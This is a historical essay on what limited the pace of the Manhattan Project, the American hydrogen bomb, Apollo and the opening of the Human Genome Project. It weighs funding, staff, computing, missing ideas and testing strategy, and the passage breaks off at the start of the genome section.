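Xenon delayed plutonium production by "several months", according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*. The delay to the bomb was probably shorter. Uranium had to spend weeks in the reactor and weeks under water before anyone could process it, and DuPont didn't finish the first extraction building until December. Even a reactor that had worked perfectly from September could hardly have supplied Los Alamos with plutonium before about the new year, and the first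 actual shipment left in early February.

### Running the plants in series

By the spring of 1944, both big uranium plants were in trouble. In late April Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves about thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy. Groves knew little of the work because Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant* credits Abelson with getting word of his work to Oppenheimer.

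Vannevar Bush and Conant had reviewed Abelson's results in 1942 and decided that the method would take too long to make a major contribution. It was a poor way to do the whole job, because it used huge amounts of steam and enriched uranium only slightly. But as a first step it only had to be quick to build. A racetrack could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so feeding it uranium with a fifth more uranium-235 would increase its uranium-235 output by about a fifth. Abelson's columns could enrich the feed by roughly that much.

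Steam was also available, because the power station for the gaseous diffusion plant was almost finished and the plant itself was not. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build 2,142 columns next to the power station, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. The contractor missed the deadline, but the first columns were working that autumn and nearly all of them by March 1945. The new plant cost less than $20 million, compared with $500 million for gaseous diffusion.

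At first the two diffusion plants fed the racetracks separately. In the final arrangement, thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further and the racetracks finished it. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, had to work out a complicated schedule for what each plant should receive, and the schedule changed as each new section began to run. None of the three plants had been built to work this way, and engineers had to modify the racetracks to take enriched feed.

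### What did parallel funding buy?

The Oak Ridge plants were more useful together than separately, whereas Nelson and Scherer treated parallel approaches as alternatives. The electromagnetic plant alone would have taken longer to collect enough uranium for a bomb, and the gaseous diffusion plant as built could not have produced bomb-grade uranium by itself. A sponsor that had picked only the best method in 1942 would have lost the help of the others.

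Funding both uranium and plutonium insured the project against the failure of either one. The two routes produced a bomb within about two weeks of each other. If the government had funded only plutonium, the first test would probably have come on the same day or a little sooner, because the uranium plants took workers and equipment that Hanford could have used. But nobody could have known this in 1942, when DuPont thought that plutonium might be in mass production by 1945 at best, and that the chances of this were low.

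Seaborg's chemists used the same strategy on a small scale. They worked on four ways of extracting plutonium and gave one priority, but in 1943 DuPont chose another for the Hanford plant. Tests at Oak Ridge later showed that the chemists' first choice was better for one of the final steps, so Hanford used both.

Designing the plutonium plant while the research was still going on led to a great deal of unused work. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, his 1945 report for the government, that a large share of the results from 1943 and 1944 would never serve their original purpose. Scientists had to study many alternatives and check even unlikely causes of failure. Most of those checks found nothing, but DuPont's extra fuel channels came from the same kind of caution.

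### The design that plutonium ruled out

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, it had a simple design for both uranium and plutonium bombs: a gun would fire one piece of the material into another. A few scientists also worked on implosion, which squeezes the material with explosives. Implosion was much harder to get right, and the laboratory treated it as a fallback.

In the spring of 1944, the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group tested plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor. It contained more of the isotope plutonium-240 than the tiny samples made earlier in cyclotrons. Plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, which brings the pieces of plutonium together fairly slowly, those neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would lose most of its explosive force. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another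 plant to separate two isotopes even closer in weight than those of uranium.

Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun in July. In August he reorganized the laboratory around implosion and created two divisions, one for explosives under the chemist George Kistiakowsky and one for the physics of the bomb under Robert Bacher. A smaller group continued with the uranium gun. The implosion teams settled the main features of their design by about the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July, less than a year after the reorganization.

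The pilot reactor probably prevented a much longer delay to the plutonium bomb. If DuPont had skipped it, as Groves skipped the pilot racetrack, Los Alamos would have had no reactor plutonium until Hanford's first delivery in February 1945. It would have learned about the problem about ten months later and spent those months on a design that could not work.

### Which was ready first, the design or the material?

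| | Uranium bomb | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | February 1945 | About the end of February 1945 |
| Parts other than the uranium or plutonium | Early May 1945 | Second week of July 1945 |
| Uranium or plutonium parts | 24 July 1945 | Early July 1945 |
| What finished last | Uranium, by about eleven weeks | Explosives, by about a week |
| First explosion | 6 August 1945 | 16 July 1945 (test) |

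Uranium separation determined when the uranium bomb was ready, and finishing the design sooner would not have made the bomb ready sooner. The designers may have had more than eleven weeks of slack, because they knew when to expect the uranium and had no reason to finish long before it arrived.

The plutonium bomb required both plutonium and a working implosion design, and the two were ready at almost the same time. Los Alamos had first hoped to hold the test on 4 July, but the molds for casting the explosives arrived late and many castings had flaws, so the explosives determined the test date in the last weeks. It is hard to say which took longer over the whole year, because plutonium arrived so slowly until May that even a perfect implosion design in February could not have led to a test before about June.

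After the Trinity test, the supply of fissile material again limited how soon bombs could be ready. The United States dropped a bomb containing the second set of plutonium parts on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Groves expected to have another bomb by about 24 August.

### What would have saved time?

The first atomic bomb test came 43 months after December 1941. The first 12 months went to research and choosing methods, the next 22 to designing and building the first Hanford reactor, and the last nine or so to getting the reactor to work, making plutonium and completing the bomb. Eliminating the research year would have sped the program up by a factor of 1.4. In December 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner. The test came about two weeks after that period ended, despite problems with the diffusion barrier, xenon in the reactor and a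 change of bomb design. This suggests that ordinary construction accounted for much of the schedule.

More money after 1942 would have saved perhaps only a few weeks. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month. The builders lacked skilled workers, electronic tubes and finished drawings, and a larger budget couldn't produce these quickly. Money mattered earlier. The uranium committee's first budget, in 1939, was $6,000, but it was that small because the officials had little belief in a bomb.

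An earlier American decision could have saved about three to five months. British scientists concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, locked his copy of the British report in his safe, and Bush waited until October for an official copy. The all-out effort began two months later. If the Americans had acted in July, most of the later steps could have started sooner, although the United States was still at peace then and might not have given the project the same priority.

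Other late decisions caused less delay than they appear to have. The first Army officer in charge put off buying the Tennessee site during the summer of 1942, and Groves bought it within two days of taking over. But the electromagnetic plant still had no final design in March 1943, so an earlier purchase would have left the land empty for longer. Groves later regretted not starting thermal diffusion sooner. If it had supplied the electromagnetic plant's racetracks with feed a fifth richer from the beginning, they would have collected the uranium they needed by the time they had actually collected five-sixths of it. Output was rising quickly by then, so this would probably have saved only a few weeks.

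Better knowledge would have saved the most time, but only if several discoveries had come early together. Knowing in 1942 how to make the barrier could have brought the uranium bomb forward by at least the eleven weeks it spent waiting, and by more if Los Alamos had then hurried the other parts. Knowing about plutonium-240 a year earlier would have given Kistiakowsky's group more time, but the gain might have been only a month because the test still had to wait for plutonium from Hanford. If xenon had been understood as well, Hanford would have delivered the plutonium sooner, and the test might have moved to the spring of 1945.

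Physicists could have worked out some of this by thinking more cleverly. They already knew that a reactor's waste products could absorb neutrons, and a more thorough search might have identified xenon. The other facts were harder to work out by reasoning, because Segrè needed plutonium from a working reactor before he could measure it, and the barrier makers had to find out by trial which sheets would survive manufacture.

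## Was the hydrogen bomb delayed by a missing idea?

A missing idea held up the American hydrogen bomb for about a year after President Truman ordered a full-scale program in January 1950. Before the order, the project was also short of staff, computers and political support, so having the idea several years earlier would probably not have produced a bomb several years earlier.

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Physicists began studying it in the summer of 1942, and a few kept working on it at Los Alamos while the rest of the laboratory built fission bombs. Until 1951 they worked mostly on one concept, the "Super", which turned out not to work. The Super's main champion, the physicist Edward Teller, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam then came up with a different concept that worked.

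| Date | Event | Months before the first full test |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | Theoretical work begins | about 124 |
| April 1946 | A conference at Los Alamos reviews the Super | 79 |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders a full-scale program | 33 |
| Mid-1950 | New calculations undermine the Super | about 28 |
| 9 March 1951 | Teller and Ulam write up the first half of the new concept | 20 |
| June 1952 | Los Alamos completes the theoretical design | 5 |
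| 1 November 1952 | First full test | 0 |

From 1942, the scientists took almost nine years to find a workable concept, including 13 months after Truman's order. They then took 20 months to turn it into a working device. If they had known the concept on the day of the order and worked just as fast afterward, they would have finished in 20 months instead of 33, or 1.65 times as fast.

### A crash program on the wrong concept

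Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* (1954) that hundreds of people spent the year after Truman's order preparing an experiment for the spring of 1951. The experiment concerned a part of the Super that few physicists seriously doubted.

Ulam, on his own initiative, had meanwhile checked the other part by hand with a colleague, C. J. Everett. They found that the calculations Teller's group had finished in 1946 were wrong. More work by Ulam and Enrico Fermi that summer made the prospects look worse. The laboratory went on preparing the experiment, and Teller proposed one complicated remedy after another.

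The new concept owed little to this activity. Ulam found his half while studying fission weapons, and Teller supplied the other half within a month. Both halves were ready before the experiment on 8 May. Bethe testified at the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's loyalty that there had been no clear technical program to follow when Truman gave his order (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

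### Were four years lost?

In 1953 a congressional committee asked leading scientists how much time the United States had lost. Teller answered four years and five months, because work had "practically stopped" between September 1945 and February 1950. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project, also thought starting in 1946 would have put the country four years ahead.

Bethe disagreed. He thought a hydrogen bomb required a workable idea, a large and competent team, very good fission bombs and fast computers. Los Alamos did not have enough control over fission bomb design until 1950 or 1951. If someone had found the idea in 1946, the laboratory would have needed much longer than 20 months to carry it out.

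He also doubted that more work in the 1940s would have produced the idea, since the extra people would have worked on the Super and, at best, learned by the autumn of 1949 that it probably wouldn't work. He compared the new concept to the discovery of fission. Before 1939, physicists looking for a way to release nuclear energy would have tried almost anything except radiochemistry, the field that led to the discovery.

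Bethe and Teller both had a stake in the answer. Bethe had hoped to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, and he wrote his account partly in anger at Teller's supporters. Teller had campaigned for the weapon for years. In the *Conclusion* of her dissertation on the program, the historian Anne Fitzpatrick notes that Teller, in his answer to Congress, left out that he had departed Los Alamos in 1946 and had suggested in 1947 putting off work on the Super for two years.

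Bethe's argument is stronger on this point. Teller's estimate in effect moves the whole program of 1950 to 1952 back to September 1945, which would put the first test in about June 1948. But the computers that did the calculations for the actual test came into use only in 1951 and 1952.

### Ideas or computing power?

In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, Fitzpatrick blames the long development mainly on a lack of computing power. The first problem anyone ran on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was a calculation for the Super in 1945 and 1946. The machine had only 1,000 bits of memory, so the scientists had to leave out several physical effects and calculate only the first half of the problem. The result didn't show whether the Super would work. Teller and his colleagues expected a better computer by 1949 or 1950, but its builders fell far behind schedule.

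People could have done the arithmetic instead. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a full calculation would take a hundred people four years. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the weapons laboratories from the Army, never paid for such a team.

But more computing power would mainly have shown sooner that the Super was a bad concept. Ulam and Everett reached a discouraging answer with slide rules, so a few good mathematicians could have raised serious doubts earlier without a computer. Nobody completed a full calculation of the Super until the late 1960s, long after the United States had hydrogen bombs. Teller and Ulam avoided the need for one by finding a concept that was easier to calculate.

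Fitzpatrick herself argues in her dissertation that computing does not explain the whole delay. She points out that Soviet scientists tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 after teams of people had done the calculations by hand. But Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analyzed the test, concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb, which weakens the comparison. Soviet scientists also used computers more after 1953, before they tested a true hydrogen bomb.

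French experience is better evidence against the computing explanation. By the mid-1960s, French weapons scientists had an IBM computer far more powerful than anything available to Los Alamos in the 1940s, but they still had no workable concept. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) describes a 1965 dispute over this. The head of the fusion group wanted all the available computing power for a new simulation program. Pierre Billaud, who ran the research center, thought the scientists needed a new concept more than a better program, and removed him from his post.

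Computers mattered more once the Americans had their idea. In 1951 and 1952, new machines did calculations in days that would have taken weeks on ENIAC and months with the methods Los Alamos had in 1947. Without these machines, the last stage would surely have taken longer than 20 months.

### Material, staff and priority

The Super required tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and the United States had no large plant to make it. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, another chapter of Fitzpatrick's dissertation, explains that scientists recognized this obstacle later than the lack of computers. Ulam's calculations in 1950 showed that the Super would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, so a plant built in 1946 would have supplied a design that was going to fail. Materials mattered more after 1951, when a shortage of a different fuel helped delay a more practical weapon until 1954.

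A shortage of staff is a more convincing explanation for the slow progress before 1950. After the war, the theoretical division shrank from more than 30 scientists to eight. It grew back to 22 by the start of 1950 and to 35 by the end of that year. Bethe reports that about half of its work between 1946 and 1949 concerned hydrogen bombs. That would equal only about four full-time theorists in 1946 and 11 at the start of 1950.

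Few leading physicists joined the project even after Truman's order. The National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* quotes Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young man and named only three senior scientists who came to work on it full-time, including Teller, who had never entirely stopped working on the bomb.

Hydrogen bomb research was short of staff partly because it had low priority. The armed forces didn't ask for a hydrogen bomb in the 1940s, and they knew little about the research. The commission's scientific advisers kept the work to a minimum because they thought a large program would ruin the effort to improve fission bombs. The Army had built Los Alamos as a temporary wartime site, and a housing shortage also made it hard to recruit people.

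Staffing and priority probably also affected when the idea came, since only a handful of people were in a position to have it. But after priority rose in 1950, most of the new effort went into the Super, so the missing idea was what held up the bomb for the next 13 months.

### How long did other countries take?

Four other countries developed hydrogen bombs after the United States. The table shows the time between each country's first fission test and its first successful test of a two-stage device, the type all five eventually built.

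| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months |

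Billaud and Journé give shorter times for the Soviet Union and Britain because they count the Soviet device of August 1953 and a disappointing British test in May 1957.

The Chinese program looks much faster than the French one mainly because China began hydrogen bomb research long before its first fission test. Zhang (2024) reports in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that officials set up a separate theory group in December 1960 so that the work wouldn't distract the scientists building the fission bomb. The group grew to nearly 40 people. China's hydrogen bomb took six years from the group's creation.

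France gave the hydrogen bomb almost no support until 1966. The Defense Ministry worried about the cost and preferred weapons it already knew how to build. In January 1966 President Charles de Gaulle, annoyed that China might build one first, demanded a test by 1968. The French succeeded 31 months later, slightly less time than the Americans took after Truman's order.

The next table counts from when each government made the weapon urgent. For China, this is February 1965, when the government set a target of 1968. Zhang's account shows that the designers still had no workable concept in the first half of 1965.

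| Country | From urgency to a workable concept | From concept to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| France | 15 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| China | at least 5 months | at most 18 months | 23 months |

All three countries took roughly a year and a half to turn the concept into a device, although they worked in different decades with different computers. The time between the first organized research and the concept varied far more, from about five years in China to almost nine in the United States.

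The French delay is therefore good evidence that priority matters. Billaud may exaggerate its importance, because he lost his post as head of the research center in 1966 and blames the ministers for much of the trouble. Under pressure from de Gaulle, the authorities replaced several scientific managers, and Billaud thinks the upheaval made the remaining scientists less willing to speak up.

### What was it worth to know that a solution existed?

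After 1952, scientists in other countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The Americans had started without knowing this, and until the spring of 1951 Bethe could still hope that nobody would ever build one.

Just knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible saved less time than one might expect. The French knew that hydrogen bombs worked and had rough information about the size and power of American weapons, but they couldn't work out from this how to build one. Chinese researchers borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library, but found only a sentence crediting the American bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's.

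The Soviet Union and Britain took one to two years less than the United States to get from their first fission tests to a hydrogen bomb. Knowing that the bomb was possible may explain some of the difference, but both countries also started later and had better computers than Los Alamos had in the 1940s.

Espionage complicates the comparison. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that he could have revealed only the failed American concept and its incomplete calculations, and that the United States revealed more by testing its bomb so early.

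In France, a hint about which concept to pursue was useful but came late. In April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer at the French research center, wrote a short report containing the right idea. His colleagues paid little attention to it, and Billaud admits he reacted badly to it himself. In early September the managers put it on the test schedule along with two other designs. Two weeks later, a hint from the British physicist William Cook confirmed that Carayol was right, and the French concentrated on his design. Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months.

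### Could more thinking have found the idea sooner?

Much of what the hydrogen bomb program lacked in 1950 was cognitive labor. The new concept didn't require a factory or a new measurement, and Bethe conceded that someone could in principle have thought of it earlier. A program with abundant machine reasoning could also have done von Neumann's 400 person-years of arithmetic quickly, so it might have saved most of the 13 months.

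Faster theory might have shortened the later work too. The theoretical design took about 15 of the last 20 months and ran into serious difficulties in early 1952. But engineers were preparing the device at the same time, so faster theory would have saved less than 15 months.

But extra reasoning might not have produced the missing idea sooner. If it had all gone into the Super, as most of the extra effort did in 1950, physicists would have learned sooner that the concept failed, but they would not necessarily have found another. Scherer's warning about parallel teams that share their leaders' assumptions fits Los Alamos well. An earlier failure could still have helped, since Bethe believed that despair over the Super drove Teller to the new idea.

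Someone must also recognize a good idea. Bethe agreed with a magazine's judgment that nine out of ten of Teller's ideas were useless and that he needed others to pick out the tenth. Carayol's colleagues left the right idea almost unused for five months. A system that generated ideas a thousand times faster would need a quick way to sort them. For the hydrogen bomb, sorting them took calculation and finally a full test.

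More calculation can occasionally produce ideas as well. Carayol's discovery began when a colleague noticed something in his computer results that he couldn't explain.

We can't estimate from one case how long such an idea normally takes, because chance plays a large part. Suppose a workable idea is equally likely to turn up in any month. By the usual 95 percent standard, a single wait of 13 months is consistent with an average wait from about 3.5 months to 43 years. Adding the French wait of 15 months narrows the range to between 5 months and almost ten years. This assumes that the problem was equally hard in both countries, though the French already knew that it had a solution.

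## What limited the speed of the Apollo program?

Most of Apollo's eight years went into building very large machines and testing them until they were safe enough to carry people. Engineers already understood the physics of a trip to the Moon, so the program was not delayed by a missing idea, as the hydrogen bomb had been. The part that held it up changed over time. In 1962 the biggest worry was the main engine of the Saturn V rocket, and by the summer of 1968 it was the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon.

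### Money and people

NASA, the American space agency, expanded enormously for Apollo. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives these figures, which include NASA's other work.

| | 1960 | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's annual budget | $0.5 billion | $5.2 billion (1965) |
| NASA's own employees | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) |
| Contractors' employees | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) |

By the same count, NASA's share of federal spending reached 5.3 percent in 1965, while CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4 percent for 1966. Apollo alone peaked at 2.2 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, according to the Congressional Research Service.

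NASA's funding for Apollo peaked in the 1966 budget year, three years before the landing, and then fell quickly. The agency could manage with less partly because it had finished most of its construction. It spent $2.2 billion on new facilities during the decade, 90 percent of it before 1966. In the last three years NASA mostly tested, repaired and flew hardware, and extra money would probably have saved less time than it had earlier.

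Money was tighter in 1963. NASA had asked for $5.75 billion, but an influential senator told President Johnson he would vote against an important tax bill unless the agency's budget stayed below $5 billion. This pressure helped lead NASA to choose a faster and riskier way of testing the Saturn V.

### An engine without a rocket

Some of the work for Apollo began years before Kennedy's speech in May 1961. Five F-1 engines, each with a thrust of 1.5 million pounds, lifted the Saturn V off the ground. The Air Force had begun the F-1 project in 1955, and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, started work on it for NASA in January 1959. Seven weeks before the speech, a prototype combustion chamber briefly reached 1.64 million pounds of thrust.

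NASA started developing this engine in 1959, before it had a rocket for the engine or a mission for the rocket, because engines usually took longer to develop than the rest of a rocket. Leonard Bostwick, who managed engine development for NASA, thought a new engine needed five to seven years. He could predict when problems would appear, but not exactly what they would be. Starting early was a form of overlapping, and Rocketdyne later had to redesign some of the engine's connections to fit the rocket.

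The F-1 engine took seven years and eight months to go from the NASA contract to full approval for crewed flight. If Rocketdyne had started in May 1961 and taken as long, the engine would have been approved in January 1969, a month after NASA actually sent three astronauts around the Moon on a Saturn V. Without the head start, a landing in July 1969 would have been very unlikely.

### Why reliability takes so long

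A Moon landing requires thousands of parts to work one after another, and the failure of a single one can end the mission. If a machine has n parts that fail independently, each works with probability r, and the machine needs all of them, then:

chance that the whole machine works = r^n

With 1,000 parts that are each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that they all work is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For that chance to reach 99 percent, each part could fail only about once in 100,000 uses. Engineers can't easily prove that a part is so reliable, because they would have to test it hundreds of thousands of times.

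Backups greatly improve reliability. If each of the 1,000 parts had a spare that failed independently, a part and its spare would both fail only once in a million uses, and the whole machine would work 99.9 percent of the time. The Saturn I, an earlier rocket with eight engines, lost one during a flight in May 1964 and still completed its mission.

But parts don't always fail independently. In 1966 NASA learned that a supplier had cast some turbine blades from the wrong steel. Inspectors had X-rayed the blades to find any that differed from the rest of their batch, so they missed batches in which every blade was wrong. Investigators eventually found ten engines with the wrong blades.

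An aircraft maker can fly the same aircraft hundreds of times before selling it, but a Saturn V could fly only once. NASA therefore did most of its testing on the ground. Rocketdyne fired each F-1 engine for an average of 650 seconds before its flight, though it would run for only about 150 seconds in flight.

### Two thousand firings of the F-1

The F-1's most serious problem was combustion instability. Burning fuel makes pressure waves, which bounce around the combustion chamber like sound in an organ pipe. If the fuel burns faster wherever the pressure rises, the waves grow stronger and can destroy the engine in a fraction of a second. Between January 1959 and May 1960, combustion became unstable on its own in 20 of 44 tests.

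Fixing the F-1's instability depended mainly on the injector, a metal plate about a meter wide that sprayed fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber through more than 6,000 holes. Rocketdyne first tried enlarging injectors that had worked in smaller engines, but they didn't work at the F-1's size. Instability destroyed an engine on 28 June 1962 and two more by the following January. Brainerd Holmes, who then ran human spaceflight at NASA, asked whether to start developing a backup engine. The engineers persuaded him that a second project would take people away from fixing the F-1.

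In October 1962 NASA and Rocketdyne began Project First to solve the problem. According to Oefelein and Yang's *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (1993), the engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests over the next four years, or roughly ten a week. They tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal walls that divide the face of the injector into compartments and help weaken the waves.

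To save time, the engineers caused instability on purpose. They set off less than a gram of explosive in the running engine and measured how quickly the pressure settled. This let them learn something from every firing, even if instability would have arisen by chance in only one of 100. The disturbance lasted more than 1.6 seconds in early tests, but less than a tenth of a second with the final injector.

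The successful changes to the F-1 engine's injector were small, such as larger fuel holes and different spray angles, but proving that they worked took about 18 months. NASA approved the injector for flight in January 1965. Later, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs without combustion instability, according to NASA.

A better theory of instability would have helped, but nobody had one. In 1962 Wernher von Braun, whose team in Huntsville, Alabama, developed the Saturn V, wrote that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of it. Engineers still didn't fully understand it in 1967, when the engine was already flying. Oefelein and Yang also found that more than 90 percent of the Project First tests used versions of a single hole pattern. Guessing the right pattern at the start would have avoided fewer than one firing in ten. To avoid more, engineers would have needed a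 way to predict the effect of each small change.

The instability probably didn't delay the landing much. The injector was ready for flight almost three years before the first Saturn V, so by then NASA was waiting for other parts.

### Testing every stage at once

NASA first planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time. The first flight, in March 1966, would have had a working first stage under two dummy stages, and the second, four months later, would have added a working second stage. No crew would have flown until the seventh rocket.

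George Mueller replaced Holmes in September 1963. He had managed tests of Air Force missiles, whose engineers had begun testing all of a rocket's stages together, an approach called "all-up" testing. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centers that he wanted the first Saturn V to fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top. The official schedule still put the first crew on the seventh rocket, but he asked planners to allow for a crew on the third if the first two flights succeeded. Von Braun's senior engineers were appalled, though von Braun eventually supported the plan.

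The first Saturn V flew on the Apollo 4 mission on 9 November 1967 and worked almost perfectly. The third Saturn V carried a crew in December 1968.

The seventh Saturn V didn't fly until November 1969. If NASA had launched at the same pace but not put a crew on a Saturn V until that flight, the landing would have slipped 11 months, to about June 1970. *George Mueller, NASA engineer who helped enable moon landing, dies at 97* (Bangor Daily News, 2015) quotes a NASA history's conclusion that a landing in 1969 would have been impossible without all-up testing.

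The true saving may have been smaller. The second stage was behind schedule, and in June 1967 engineers had to take the assembled rocket apart to check it for faulty welds. Under the old plan, NASA could have flown the first stage with dummy upper stages while it waited. But workers would have had to rebuild parts of the launch site for each version of the rocket, so an estimate of several months to a year seems reasonable.

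In return, NASA accepted a greater risk of losing an expensive rocket and learning little from it. If each of the three stages had a 90 percent chance of working the first time, there would be only a 73 percent chance that all three worked on the first flight. If the first stage exploded, NASA would lose the two upper stages and the spacecraft without having tested them. The astronaut Michael Collins thought that recovering from an exploded Saturn V could have taken several years. According to Missouri S&T, Mueller said that if his plan had failed, "the whole Apollo program and my reputation would have gone down the drain".

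The second flight, Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, came closer to failure. The rocket shook lengthwise because the first-stage engines vibrated at nearly the same frequency as the rocket's structure. A fuel line then broke in one of the five second-stage engines. The automatic command to close that engine's oxygen valve went to a different engine by mistake, so both shut down. A similar line failed in the third stage, which could not restart.

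The broken fuel lines show why ground tests could not find every fault. The same kind of line had survived ground tests at higher pressures and stronger vibrations than it would meet in flight. Engineers then tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, liquid hydrogen had chilled the line so much that the surrounding air turned to liquid and cushioned the vibration, which could not happen in space. Someone could have thought of the vacuum test before the flight, so better reasoning might have prevented this failure. Engineers demonstrated the repairs in August, four months after the failure.

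NASA put a crew on the next Saturn V, though the rocket's flight record offered little statistical support for the decision. Even two perfect flights would have ruled out only success rates below about 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Managers relied instead on ground tests and on their explanation of what had gone wrong.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 command module, the crew's cabin, killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous because the rocket contained no fuel.

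Engineers gave the command module a hatch that opened outward and used far fewer flammable materials. They also replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. NASA had planned to launch Apollo 1 in February 1967, but no Apollo crew flew until Apollo 7 in October 1968, 20 months later.

The United States had launched no astronauts since November 1966. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* notes that this gap of just under two years was about as long as the one between the Mercury and Gemini flights. So a long pause would not have been unusual even without the Apollo 1 fire.

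The table compares Mueller's official schedule of 1963 with the actual dates.

| Flight | Planned | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturn V | January 1967 | November 1967 | 10 months |
| Second Saturn V | April 1967 | April 1968 | 12 months |
| First Apollo crew | April 1967 | October 1968 | 18 months |
| First crew on a Saturn V | April 1968 | December 1968 | 8 months |

The fire probably delayed the landing by much less than it delayed the first crewed flight, because the Saturn V and the lunar module were also late. The lunar module did not carry a crew until March 1969, five months after the redesigned command module was ready. The fire may still have delayed the landing by a few months, because engineers also had to remove flammable materials from the lunar module.

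### Waiting for the lunar module

NASA first planned to test the command and lunar modules together in Earth orbit on Apollo 8. In August 1968 George Low, who managed the spacecraft program in Houston, saw that the lunar module was falling behind schedule. Apollo Explorer reports that the flight looked likely to slip to February or March 1969. Low suggested sending the command module to orbit the Moon without the lunar module.

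The plan to send Apollo 8 to the Moon was bold, since the redesigned command module had not yet carried a crew and the previous Saturn V had lost three engines in flight. NASA waited for Apollo 7 to succeed before making the final decision. Apollo 8 left for the Moon on 21 December. Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit in March, Apollo 10 took it close to the Moon's surface in May, and Apollo 11 landed in July.

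The lunar module therefore limited the program's speed in its last months. In December, NASA had a rocket and a command module ready to go to the Moon, but the lunar module was not ready. The landing could have happened earlier if the lunar module had been finished sooner, but not if only the command module had. Before August, the Saturn V may have limited the program just as much, because engineers had not yet shown that its repairs worked.

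Low's plan used the time NASA spent waiting for the lunar module, though it didn't make the module ready any sooner. The crew of Apollo 8 tested navigation and communication near the Moon, which NASA might otherwise have had to do on a later flight. The last three missions up to the landing were a little over two months apart, so an extra flight would have delayed the landing from July to about September. NASA would still have met Kennedy's deadline, but with less time to recover from an accident.

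The late lunar module was only one reason for the change to Apollo 8's mission. In Air & Space's *To Boldly Go*, Frank Borman, the mission's commander, recalled hearing that the Soviet Union might send a man around the Moon before the end of the year. Competition may explain why NASA accepted so much risk, but the lunar module would have been late even without it.

### Apollo and Artemis

NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, has had much less money than Apollo. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that, in 2025 dollars, Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing and Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing. As of March 2026, he expected Artemis to land in 2028, 11 years after the program began.

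Apollo's budget rose tenfold in its first few years and peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money. Artemis has averaged about $6 billion a year, and for most of its history that amount hardly changed, regardless of the problems the engineers faced. NASA also lost about a fifth of its employees in 2025 and now has about 14,000, fewer than half as many as at Apollo's peak.

Dreier thinks Artemis's smaller budget helps explain its longer schedule. The comparison can't show how much longer Apollo would have taken with less money, because the programs' aims differ. Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back by a fixed date, while Artemis is also meant to prepare for a permanent base and help private companies build a regular delivery service to the Moon. Artemis can also use rockets, launch sites and knowledge that Apollo's engineers had to create, so it should need less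 money for a single landing.

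## Did money, competition or better machines speed up the Human Genome Project?

Better machines did the most to speed up the Human Genome Project. Competition got a rough draft out sooner, and extra money helped mainly because the machines had made sequencing cheaper. The three effects are hard to separate because the sequencing machine introduced in 1998 also led to the competitor's creation. The project never had a crash program's budget, so it shows what better tools can do when spending grows only moderately.

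### Eight years for the first 6 percent

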